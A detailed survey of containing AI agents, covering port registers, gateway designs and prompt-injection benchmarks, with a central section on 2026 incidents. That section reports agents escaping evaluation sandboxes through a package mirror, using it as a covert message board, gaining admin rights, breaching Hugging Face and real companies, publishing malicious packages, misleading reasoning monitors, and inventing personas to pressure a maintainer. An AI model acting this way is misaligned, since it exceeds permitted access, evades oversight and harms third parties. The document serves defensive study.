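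The guarantee for KAIROS also holds only if its three channels are the only ways out. Hempel and colleagues leave covert channels and escapes from the virtual machine out of scope, and their proof does not show that a given virtual machine has no fourth channel.

KAIROS also treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes the provider does not work with the attacker. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that the provider receives whatever the agent sends it, even if every tool call needs a proof. The illustrative register has no row for this connection, although everything the coding agent reads may pass through it. A team can add a row that lists the provider as a permitted recipient, or run the model inside the isolated environment.

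### Counts of the paths in real systems

Few researchers have tested whether every path in a working system reaches the check. The most direct count is in *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), which describes a gateway inside Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents there run as WebAssembly, a sandboxed program format, and can reach the rest of the system only through functions the operating system provides.

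Son's first version reported 123 paths. The test found them by working through the combinations of argument types and errors in the definitions of 15 such functions. It counted one path for every place where a combination led to a side effect, which came to about eight per function. A counter in the gateway then confirmed that each path triggered exactly one check.

Son later withdrew this claim after rebuilding the test. The new version counts functions, tools and system calls, and finds 59 paths:

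| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No decision needed | Unchecked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The six gaps are calls that store and fetch data, write and read saved values, and send and receive messages. These omissions are serious because the calls are ports to fields and to other programs. Son plans to close the gaps and until then claims complete coverage only for the first two rows.

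The total fell even though the new test covers more of the system. The old test generated all its paths from the interface that the gateway was built to cover, so it could not have found a route outside that interface. Similarly, a team that tests only the ports in its own register cannot find one that is missing from it.

The new count assumes the software that translates WebAssembly into machine code has no flaws, although researchers have found such flaws in the past. It also doesn't measure whether the checks make good decisions. In Son's own benchmark, the gateway let through 7 of 37 dangerous calls.

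*guardscope* (2026) compares control designs by listing the paths through which an agent's harness can carry out an action and working out which paths each type of control checks. Five paths bypass every design that does not extend to the kernel. Whether a control checks some of the other paths depends on the set-up. For example, if a tool's own code calls a second tool on another server, a gateway checks that call only when the tool sends it through the gateway. Roy's coding agent also had routes that none of its controls covered.

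*Matoi* (2026) reports an experiment in which software used a supplied list of paths to choose where to place checks. The test system used real running programs to edit documents, grant access and queue notifications. When the list was incomplete but marked as complete, the system wrongly reported full coverage in all 45 cases. This is unsurprising because the software had no information about the missing paths, but it means that a tool that calculates coverage from a register cannot confirm that the register is complete.

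### Listing the ports or isolating the agent first

A team can start with a working agent and look for its ports, or start with an agent that can reach nothing and open ports as its tasks require. Both methods produce a list, but a port forgotten under the first stays open and may go unnoticed until something leaks. Under the second, a forgotten port stays closed and makes a task fail, which somebody will probably investigate.

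Isolation also gives the team fewer things to list. A KAIROS virtual machine, for example, has three channels, but one of them is the whole network, so the team still has to divide it into sites and services and write a rule for each. A complete list is easier to make at the edge of a virtual machine, but the team doesn't learn much from it about what the agent can do.

Ports opened later can undo some of the isolation. Lampson's rule was that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. A team can confine sub-agents and tool servers on its own machines, but not a tool server that someone else runs, so it has to trust that server or send it nothing sensitive.

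Isolating first is probably better for a new agent. For an agent that already runs on an employee's laptop with access to everything, isolating first could interrupt a lot of work at once. The team could instead list the ports the agent uses over a few weeks, then move it into an isolated environment with only those ports open. The list might miss a rarely used port, but the agent would fail visibly when it needed that port.

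For some effects, the team doesn't need a complete list of ports, because it can protect the resource instead of the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues call this custody. In the illustrative register, the harness holds the payment credential, so the payment service refuses requests that the agent sends by any other route, listed or not. Custody also works for bookings and changes to a repository, but it can't stop a secret from leaving once the agent has read it, because an attacker's server will accept the secret from anyone.

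### How a team could settle the question for its own agent

The team first has to decide what "complete" covers. It can claim completeness port by port, much as Santos-Grueiro drops a security claim only for unchecked routes. The coding agent's register might be complete for payments but not for web requests.

*ZeroGate* (2026) suggests two tests. In the first, an operator uses the agent's actual credentials to call the destination directly, bypassing the gate. In the second, the operator switches the gate off and checks that no other program can carry out the action. The routes to try include retries, other credentials, commands started from a shell and background workers. For the coding agent, the team could switch off the proxy and try to reach a documentation site from the shell. If the page loads, the register is missing a port.

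As a third test, the team could have the kernel log every connection and every write outside the workspace during a few weeks of ordinary work, then match each entry to a row in the register. An entry with no matching row indicates a missing port or an error in a rule. This avoids the flaw in Son's first test, because the kernel's log does not come from the register. The test can still miss routes that the agent didn't use in those weeks.

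Failed attempts at a bypass don't prove that none exists, as Anderson observed of hired attackers. The team can reduce the remaining doubt by isolating the agent more strictly, and should repeat the tests whenever a tool, credential or version changes.

For covert channels, the team needs an estimate instead of a test. If it thinks unlisted channels could carry at most 60 bits per task, it can compare that limit with the size of the smallest secret the agent can read. A 240-bit key could leak over four tasks, and a six-digit security code, at about 20 bits, could leak in one.

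## Cases in which effects went through a port nobody was watching

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during tests of how well models can break into computer systems. The agents used interfaces that people had provided for another purpose, left open by mistake, or permitted without a narrow rule. The disclosures record what each port was for, what passed through it and who noticed, so readers can check a port register against each case.

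### The package mirror at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated containers. To let the agents install software without contacting public package sites directly, the company ran an internal package mirror on Artifactory. Many runs shared one credential for the mirror. It was partly a safety measure, which may have made it easy to overlook that it was also a port.

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it could not access them. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the mirror, and accidentally left a file on the mirror. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and deliberately left a note on the mirror asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the mirror as a message board. According to OpenAI, they needed only the shared credential to do this.

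By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the mirror's software to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board. A month later, agents used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the mirror. Staff had several chances to notice, as the dates in OpenAI's report show:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board in early July |
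| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a test and found the board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | The mirror stopped working under the volume of agent activity | Responders found that agents had administrator rights, and replaced the mirror; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | The security tool detected unusual account activity linked to the mirror | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

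OpenAI responded more strongly to the outage than to either of the earlier warnings. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. But on July 8, the day after tests resumed, agents reached the internet again and started a new board on the replacement mirror.

These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some looked for material about the test on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They found access keys that users had exposed on the public web. Between July 11 and 13, they used these keys, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code in 41 worker processes on its production servers and download four private code repositories.

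### Who used the board, and why

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group.

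The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents that could work longer on a task were more likely to join the board.

Before an agent misuses any port, a team could check that the agent's task has a permitted solution and treat a long series of failures as a reason to look at what it tries next.

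The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

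Blocking the direct route to the internet was not enough. On July 9, an agent that had broken out of its container tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the mirror.

### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. The company had detected the intrusion from several signals together, using a system in which language models sort through security alerts. For Hugging Face, the port was the software that processes uploaded datasets. It was meant to take in data, but a malicious dataset could make it run code.

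Hugging Face closed the routes the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerting so that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, while OpenAI's later report adds the private code repositories. The difference is probably because Hugging Face published while it was still assessing the damage. The two accounts agree on how the attack began, and credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

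In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents did not need to be stealthy to get far, because they could try many routes faster than people could read the alerts.

### The register row for the mirror

The table fills in the row that could have applied to OpenAI's mirror. The limit of 20 requests is made up.

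| Entry | What the row would contain | Event it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to | A field shared by all runs, and the internet, because the mirror fetches packages from outside | The message board and the internet access |
| Constraint on agents | Downloads of listed packages only, from a separate cache for each run | The message board |
| Constraint on the mirror | Connections only to named package sites, enforced by a firewall that the mirror cannot change | The internet access |
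| Monitoring signal | Alert at any write that an installation does not need, any connection to an unlisted address, or 20 requests in an hour for things that are not packages | The first stray files and notes |
| Response to an alert | Pause the run within 30 minutes unless someone can show that the alert is false | The decision on June 27 |
| Rollback option | Delete the cache and replace the credentials; none for messages that agents have already read or data that has left | The wiped message board |

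The separate caches matter most. The illustrative register for a coding agent has a read-only credential that no other agent shares, which would have made the May board harder to start. But METR found that agents could leave messages on the July board with only the permissions needed to install packages. The software was not designed to keep users' activity apart. OpenAI had already removed the shared credential by then, so the board's return is fairly direct evidence that better credentials alone would not have been enough.

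The firewall has to be separate from the mirror because agents took control of the mirror. A rule in the mirror's settings would have lasted only until they gained administrator rights.

The monitoring signal would have had plenty to detect. The first file agents are known to have written to the mirror dates from April 20, three weeks before the first message. By July, ordinary use was a small part of the traffic. From a copy of the part of the mirror that held the main board, METR estimated that under 5 per cent of the entries other than messages looked like legitimate use. This was a first impression from a sample, but an alert would not have needed a precise figure.

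Replacing the mirror in July erased the old messages but did not undo the training of the main model in the incident, a limit of the rollback entry that a team might not expect. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the first board existed, and found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. OpenAI stopped using the model and locked away its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

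OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now requires high-risk runs to use virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, and bars them from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### A port believed closed at Anthropic

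OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a machine at a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

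The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the internet was in fact open. Claude reached real systems in three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It did so in four runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
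- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before PyPI's own security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

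There were signals throughout, as the machines were connecting to public addresses and in some runs the models wrote in their reasoning that the systems they had reached were real. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs had finished. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the activity either.

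Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the review had missed, in further transcripts from runs with internet access. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The first search had looked where the company believed internet access was possible, and the company had been wrong about that before. The larger search looked for actual connections to public addresses, so it did not rely on that belief.

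### Why the prompt could not close the port

A register that lists only open ports would have no row for the internet in these exercises, because everyone involved believed it was closed. The register therefore needs rows for closed ports too, with the date someone last tested whether each was closed. Trying to load a public web page from inside the test machine would probably have exposed the mistake before the first run.

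Telling the model that a port is closed may make things worse. In July, Anthropic thought the prompt had led Claude to mistake real systems for part of the simulation, and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

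The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. The open connection and the model's behaviour both contributed, but only the connection could have been checked with certainty in advance.

The same study also shows that a model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI, however, estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The two results don't conflict, since the models and monitors differ, but an alert on any connection to a public address would have worked in Anthropic's exercises regardless of what the model wrote.

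Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to:

- verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, with the model's own service as the only outside connection
- confirm that each task has a solution
- state in the prompt what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions
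- monitor runs as they happen, and end any run that goes outside its scope.

Within the company, a classifier now blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs.

### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The open port was internet access, which AISI deliberately gave the agents so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

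In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent, and the difference between the models is less certain than it appears from these counts.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It submitted the code for review on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also sent messages and files directly to real people. One agent left public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Separate runs could therefore influence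 each other through GitHub, as they had through the package mirror at OpenAI.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert depended on the agent using an unusual network. If the agent had used only ordinary connections to GitHub, the institute might have found out later.

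The damage was limited mainly because people outside the institute were careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but considers that several cases came close to causing it.

A register that listed this port could still have failed if its row allowed "internet access" as a whole. Downloading tools requires much less than that. Separate rows could permit downloads from named sites and refuse new accounts, uploads and messages to people. As with Claude Cowork, a proxy would have to check the requests as well as the site.

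AISI already had such detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to these. It will also require a justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this error explains every case, because agents also went out of scope when they had the instructions they needed.

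### Evidence from tests with safeguards off

These cases cannot show how often agents misuse ports, because the organisations involved chose what to disclose, and organisations seldom publish a report when a rule stops an agent. Anthropic's 141,006 runs cannot be used as the denominator, because Anthropic does not say how many of them actually had open internet access.

The tests also made misuse more likely than in ordinary work. The tasks were to attack computer systems, some had no permitted solution, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production software and instructions cut the rate at which a model compromised outside infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied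 in depth. Both companies were testing their own safeguards after the event.

The start of the message board is harder to attribute to the test conditions. The agents that left the first files and notes in May were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database, and nobody had told them to attack anything. An ordinary agent that lacks a file could do the same on any shared medium it can write to.

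Outside scrutiny is still limited. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could redact the report. The two organisations agreed on the questions, which did not include how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The investigators spent six days on site and took no payment. Because they had so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the incident. They could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

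### Four kinds of failure

The incidents involve four different failures, each in a different part of the register:

| Failure | Where it happened | Entry at fault | View it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted use | Agents at OpenAI used a package mirror to exchange messages | What the port leads to | Permissions understate what an agent can bring about |
| Wrong state | The internet was open in Anthropic's tests | Whether the port is open | The check belongs at the operating-system boundary |
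| Wide scope | AISI allowed general internet access for a task that needed downloads | The constraint | Each task should get only the permissions it needs |
| Ignored signal | Staff at OpenAI let a run continue after the alert of June 27 | The response to an alert | Sequences of actions must be monitored |

The unlisted use of the mirror is the strongest evidence for looking beyond individual permissions. Permission to install packages looked harmless for each agent separately, but together the agents could use it to share credentials and divide up work. The case also shows that a register can list every port and still omit some of what those ports can carry. The mirror was a well-known storage service, not a covert channel, and anyone drawing up a register would have included it.

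Anthropic's open connection is a reason to check access at the boundary, because neither the prompt nor the model's beliefs could change whether the machine was connected. It also shows that a misconfigured boundary gives no protection, so boundaries need testing as well as enforcement.

AISI's case fits the argument for narrow permissions well and gives some support to holding effects back. Code submitted for review is a held effect because it does nothing to the project until a maintainer accepts it. The malicious package on PyPI had no such delay, and 15 systems ran it before it was removed.

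The ignored alert is only partial evidence for monitoring. It came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and by June 27 responders at OpenAI had linked the scanning, the test and the message board, which is the kind of connection path monitoring is meant to reveal. But they had no rule requiring them to stop the run after such a finding.

Even a short delay in stopping agents can be harmful once they have got this far. On July 19, between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own cloud storage for passwords and keys. A monitoring entry should therefore name someone who is on duty and can stop the run within minutes.

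## What strict port control costs in finished work and human attention

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened the constraints on their test environments. An agent that does somebody's daily work is harder to constrain because it has to send messages, download packages and pay for things, and a rule that blocks an attacker may also block that work. Closing every port would make the agent safe but useless, but researchers disagree about how tight the constraints can be before the agent is no longer worth using.

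Strict port control makes some tasks fail by blocking a step they need. Other tasks get finished only because a person approved the step, and people have limited attention for approvals.

### Measuring attacks and finished work together

AgentDojo, the benchmark that several of the designs above used, measures both protection and finished work. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (banking, Slack, travel and office work) and 629 injection cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user may ask the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads while doing so. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that the benchmark checks the final state of the simulated accounts and the record of tool calls to determine whether an attack succeeded.

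Three figures measure the effect of any defence. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes during one.

Hempel and colleagues used AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, to compare KAIROS, their system for holding effects, with five other defences. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each piece of outside content, and spotlighting marks that content as data. An injection detector is a separate model that looks for planted instructions. CaMeL fixes a program in advance, and Progent limits tool calls with a policy.

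| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% | 43.8 |
| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% | 41.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% | 48.5 |
| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 36.3 |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 37.9 |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% | 69.2 |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% | 82.8 |

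The last column combines security and usefulness in one number:

combined score = benign utility × (1 − attack success rate)

For KAIROS, this is 85.1 × (1 − 0.027) = 82.8.

CaMeL scores lower than having no defence. A team whose agent can make payments would probably disagree with that ranking, since the undefended agent carried out almost half of the attacks. The formula makes sense only if an unfinished task and a successful attack do similar amounts of harm. For an irreversible port, the first two columns are more useful than the last.

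Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with KAIROS than without it. An undefended agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task. When KAIROS refuses an action, it notifies the agent, which can then return to the task.

### Refusing whatever is uncertain

Hempel and colleagues also ran KAIROS in a strict setting, which refuses every effect it can't confirm is acceptable under its policy. Benign utility fell by about half, from 85.1 to 42.7 per cent, and attack success hardly changed. The strict setting reduces benign utility about as much as CaMeL does, although the two systems work quite differently.

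The policy had approved 83 per cent of the effects in ordinary runs. Refusing the other 17 per cent halved the amount of finished work, because one refusal can ruin a whole task. If refusals were independent, a task with four effects would have only a 47 per cent chance of having none refused.

Nearly all of those refusals would have been mistakes, since the second model released all but one of the uncertain effects it judged in ordinary runs. On this benchmark, then, strict control reduced finished work mainly by refusing effects that the second model would have allowed. Checking with the second model used 17.7 per cent more tokens in ordinary runs and 33.6 per cent more under attack. The CaMeL paper reports that its design needs almost three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

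There are several reasons for caution about these results:

- An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for KAIROS to judge, so the test left out the virtual machine.
- The adapter's events named the tool and its arguments. At a real boundary, the monitor would have only file operations and web requests to go on.
- GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and companies now deploy much stronger agents.
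- Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they were testing their own system.
- Nobody was available to approve a blocked action. This counts against Progent, which expects a person to approve wider permissions.

They did repeat the comparison with two other models, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-3.3-70B, and KAIROS again had the highest combined score.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

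*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes strict defences look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. For the others, a defence can hold the agent to a plan made from the user's request. AgentDojo also contains few helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so a defence loses little by ignoring every instruction it finds.

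Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 injection cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to follow. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools available.

Hempel and colleagues ran KAIROS on these tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and took the other figures from the benchmark's own paper:

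| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 31.2% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| Injection detector | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| KAIROS | 1.7% | 51.7% | 37.1% |

Progent completed 78.2 per cent of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but 6.7 per cent here. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of writing an accurate policy for a larger set of tools. The detector could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so it blocked almost everything.

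KAIROS did much better without an attacker, but under attack it completed a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Tasks that continued after KAIROS held one effect kept 90 per cent of their utility, and those that continued after it held two or more kept 62 per cent. Later steps often need the real result of an earlier one, which a stand-in reply can't supply.

Some of these holds are repeats. If an agent finds a supplier's address in an email and writes to it twice, KAIROS holds both messages, because the address still counts as untrusted after the judge releases the first. Hempel and colleagues suggest letting one release cover later effects that use the same value for the same destination. This would mean fewer holds but a less careful check on each message.

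### Attackers who adapt

*AgentDojo* (2024) also uses attacks with fixed wording, although it was designed so that other researchers could add attacks that adapt to a defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo*. A language model keeps a ranked list of planted texts and the number of times each has worked. It analyses why the best ones succeeded, writes a new one, tries it on the defended agent and updates the list. It has no information about which defence the agent uses.

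The detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of attacks by the adaptive attacker succeeded. Ma and colleagues conclude that testing with fixed attacks often makes defences look much stronger than they are, and that controls on what an agent may do hold up better than filters on what it reads.

Hempel and colleagues gave this attacker six rounds to improve each of 389 attacks. It succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time against KAIROS, compared with 52.4 per cent in the published results for an undefended agent. It succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent, which did slightly worse than KAIROS on ordinary tasks. An attacker who knew how KAIROS works would presumably do better than one who learned only whether each attempt succeeded.

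Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests by how much they leave unspecified. In the most precise requests, the user specifies both the action and its details. In others, the user specifies the action but the agent must find a detail in a document, such as the amount to pay on a bill. In the vaguest, the user tells the agent to do whatever a document asks. Attacks succeeded far more often on the vaguest requests.

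Strict control also interferes most with vague requests, because nobody can write a narrow permission for an action the user hasn't named. Better rules probably won't remove this conflict. A team can reduce it by having users confirm the action after the agent has read the document, though this takes some of their attention.

### PACE and newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report a much smaller cost, using more recent models. PACE makes two checks just before each tool call runs:

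1. It keeps a graph of where the agent's data came from. If there is a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, it looks for the cheapest way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.
2. It turns the user's request into a limited grant of authority, covering such things as the resources, the arguments and the budget, and checks whether the call's effects fall within it.

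If the first check would block a call that the second finds authorised, PACE can let it through.

PACE was tested on eight benchmarks with one model each from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In 79 comparisons, each covering one type of attack on one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of any defence in 62, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in three. On the full benchmarks, it never reduced utility by more than three percentage points relative to an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, the GPT-5.6 agent completed 73.6 per cent of tasks with PACE and 74.8 per cent without it, while CaMeL completed between 0 and 4 per cent.

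A smaller test of PACE's separate parts gave less favourable results. The first check alone cut utility from 76.8 to 13.6 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 66.7 per cent to zero on AgentDyn. Blocking every suspicious path therefore removes most or all of the agent's utility unless something else can establish that the user wanted the action. The complete system still halved utility on AgentDyn, to 33.3 per cent. This test used a different mixture of tasks and only the Qwen model, so the three-point figure may not hold for every kind of work.

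Li and colleagues also tested a looser version of PACE than the one whose guarantees they proved. When the looser version lets a blocked call through, the proof that no unsafe path remains may no longer apply. They chose usefulness over a guarantee, much as Hempel and colleagues did by trusting a second model.

The two comparisons disagree about CaMeL. Hempel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent on AgentDojo, while Li and colleagues measured 28 per cent with DeepSeek and 36 per cent with GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues' figures are higher partly because they reported the most successful type of attack for each model. Differences in how each team set up CaMeL may also matter. In either case, the results a team reports for a rival's system are less reliable than their precision implies.

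### Rules that help an agent finish

A constraint does not always reduce the amount of work an agent finishes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an airline's customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any well-formed request. The airline's rules forbid cancelling certain tickets, but the cancellation tool did not enforce them. When the agent broke a rule, the tool reported success and left the booking in the wrong state. Of the failures in the study, 78 per cent were silent in this way.

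The four added gates are small pieces of ordinary code that compare a proposed change with the database and either allow it or refuse it with a reason. With the gates, the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share for GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but that test was not repeated.

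One gate, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, accounted for nearly all the improvement, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. Another gate was right only 5 per cent of the time. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced the shop's rules.

How much work a constraint prevents and how much human attention it requires depend largely on how precisely somebody can write it. Ports that lead to a system are the best candidates for strict control, because a rule can refer to a fare class or a payee. The cancellation gate, for example, made the agent safer and more useful.

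### What people do with approval prompts

When no rule settles whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve enough prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

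Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its Codex agent approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. A better test of carelessness is whether people notice a request they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

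The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic was also about to make its own automatic reviewer the default in place of these prompts, so an independent replication would be useful. But the decline over a session fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated.

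People do better when they are looking for threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Players caught about two thirds of the threats, but around a third of the commands were threats and the players knew they were being tested. Only 20.8 per cent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

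Besides fatigue, part of the explanation is the pressure to deliver work on time, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The prompts are also often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. In 31 of the 290 file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user had approved a prompt of this kind. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

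Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of requests for individual actions but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. Many of those rejected plans were probably changes of mind rather than safety objections. Still, the rejections show that people read a plan, so one decision about a plan may be worth more than dozens about individual actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which a port register already records in its rollback column.

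### Rules that users write themselves

Users can also save attention by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

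One group had to approve or reject every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These people answered 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. Yan also found that they saved little time overall, counting the minutes they spent choosing rules.

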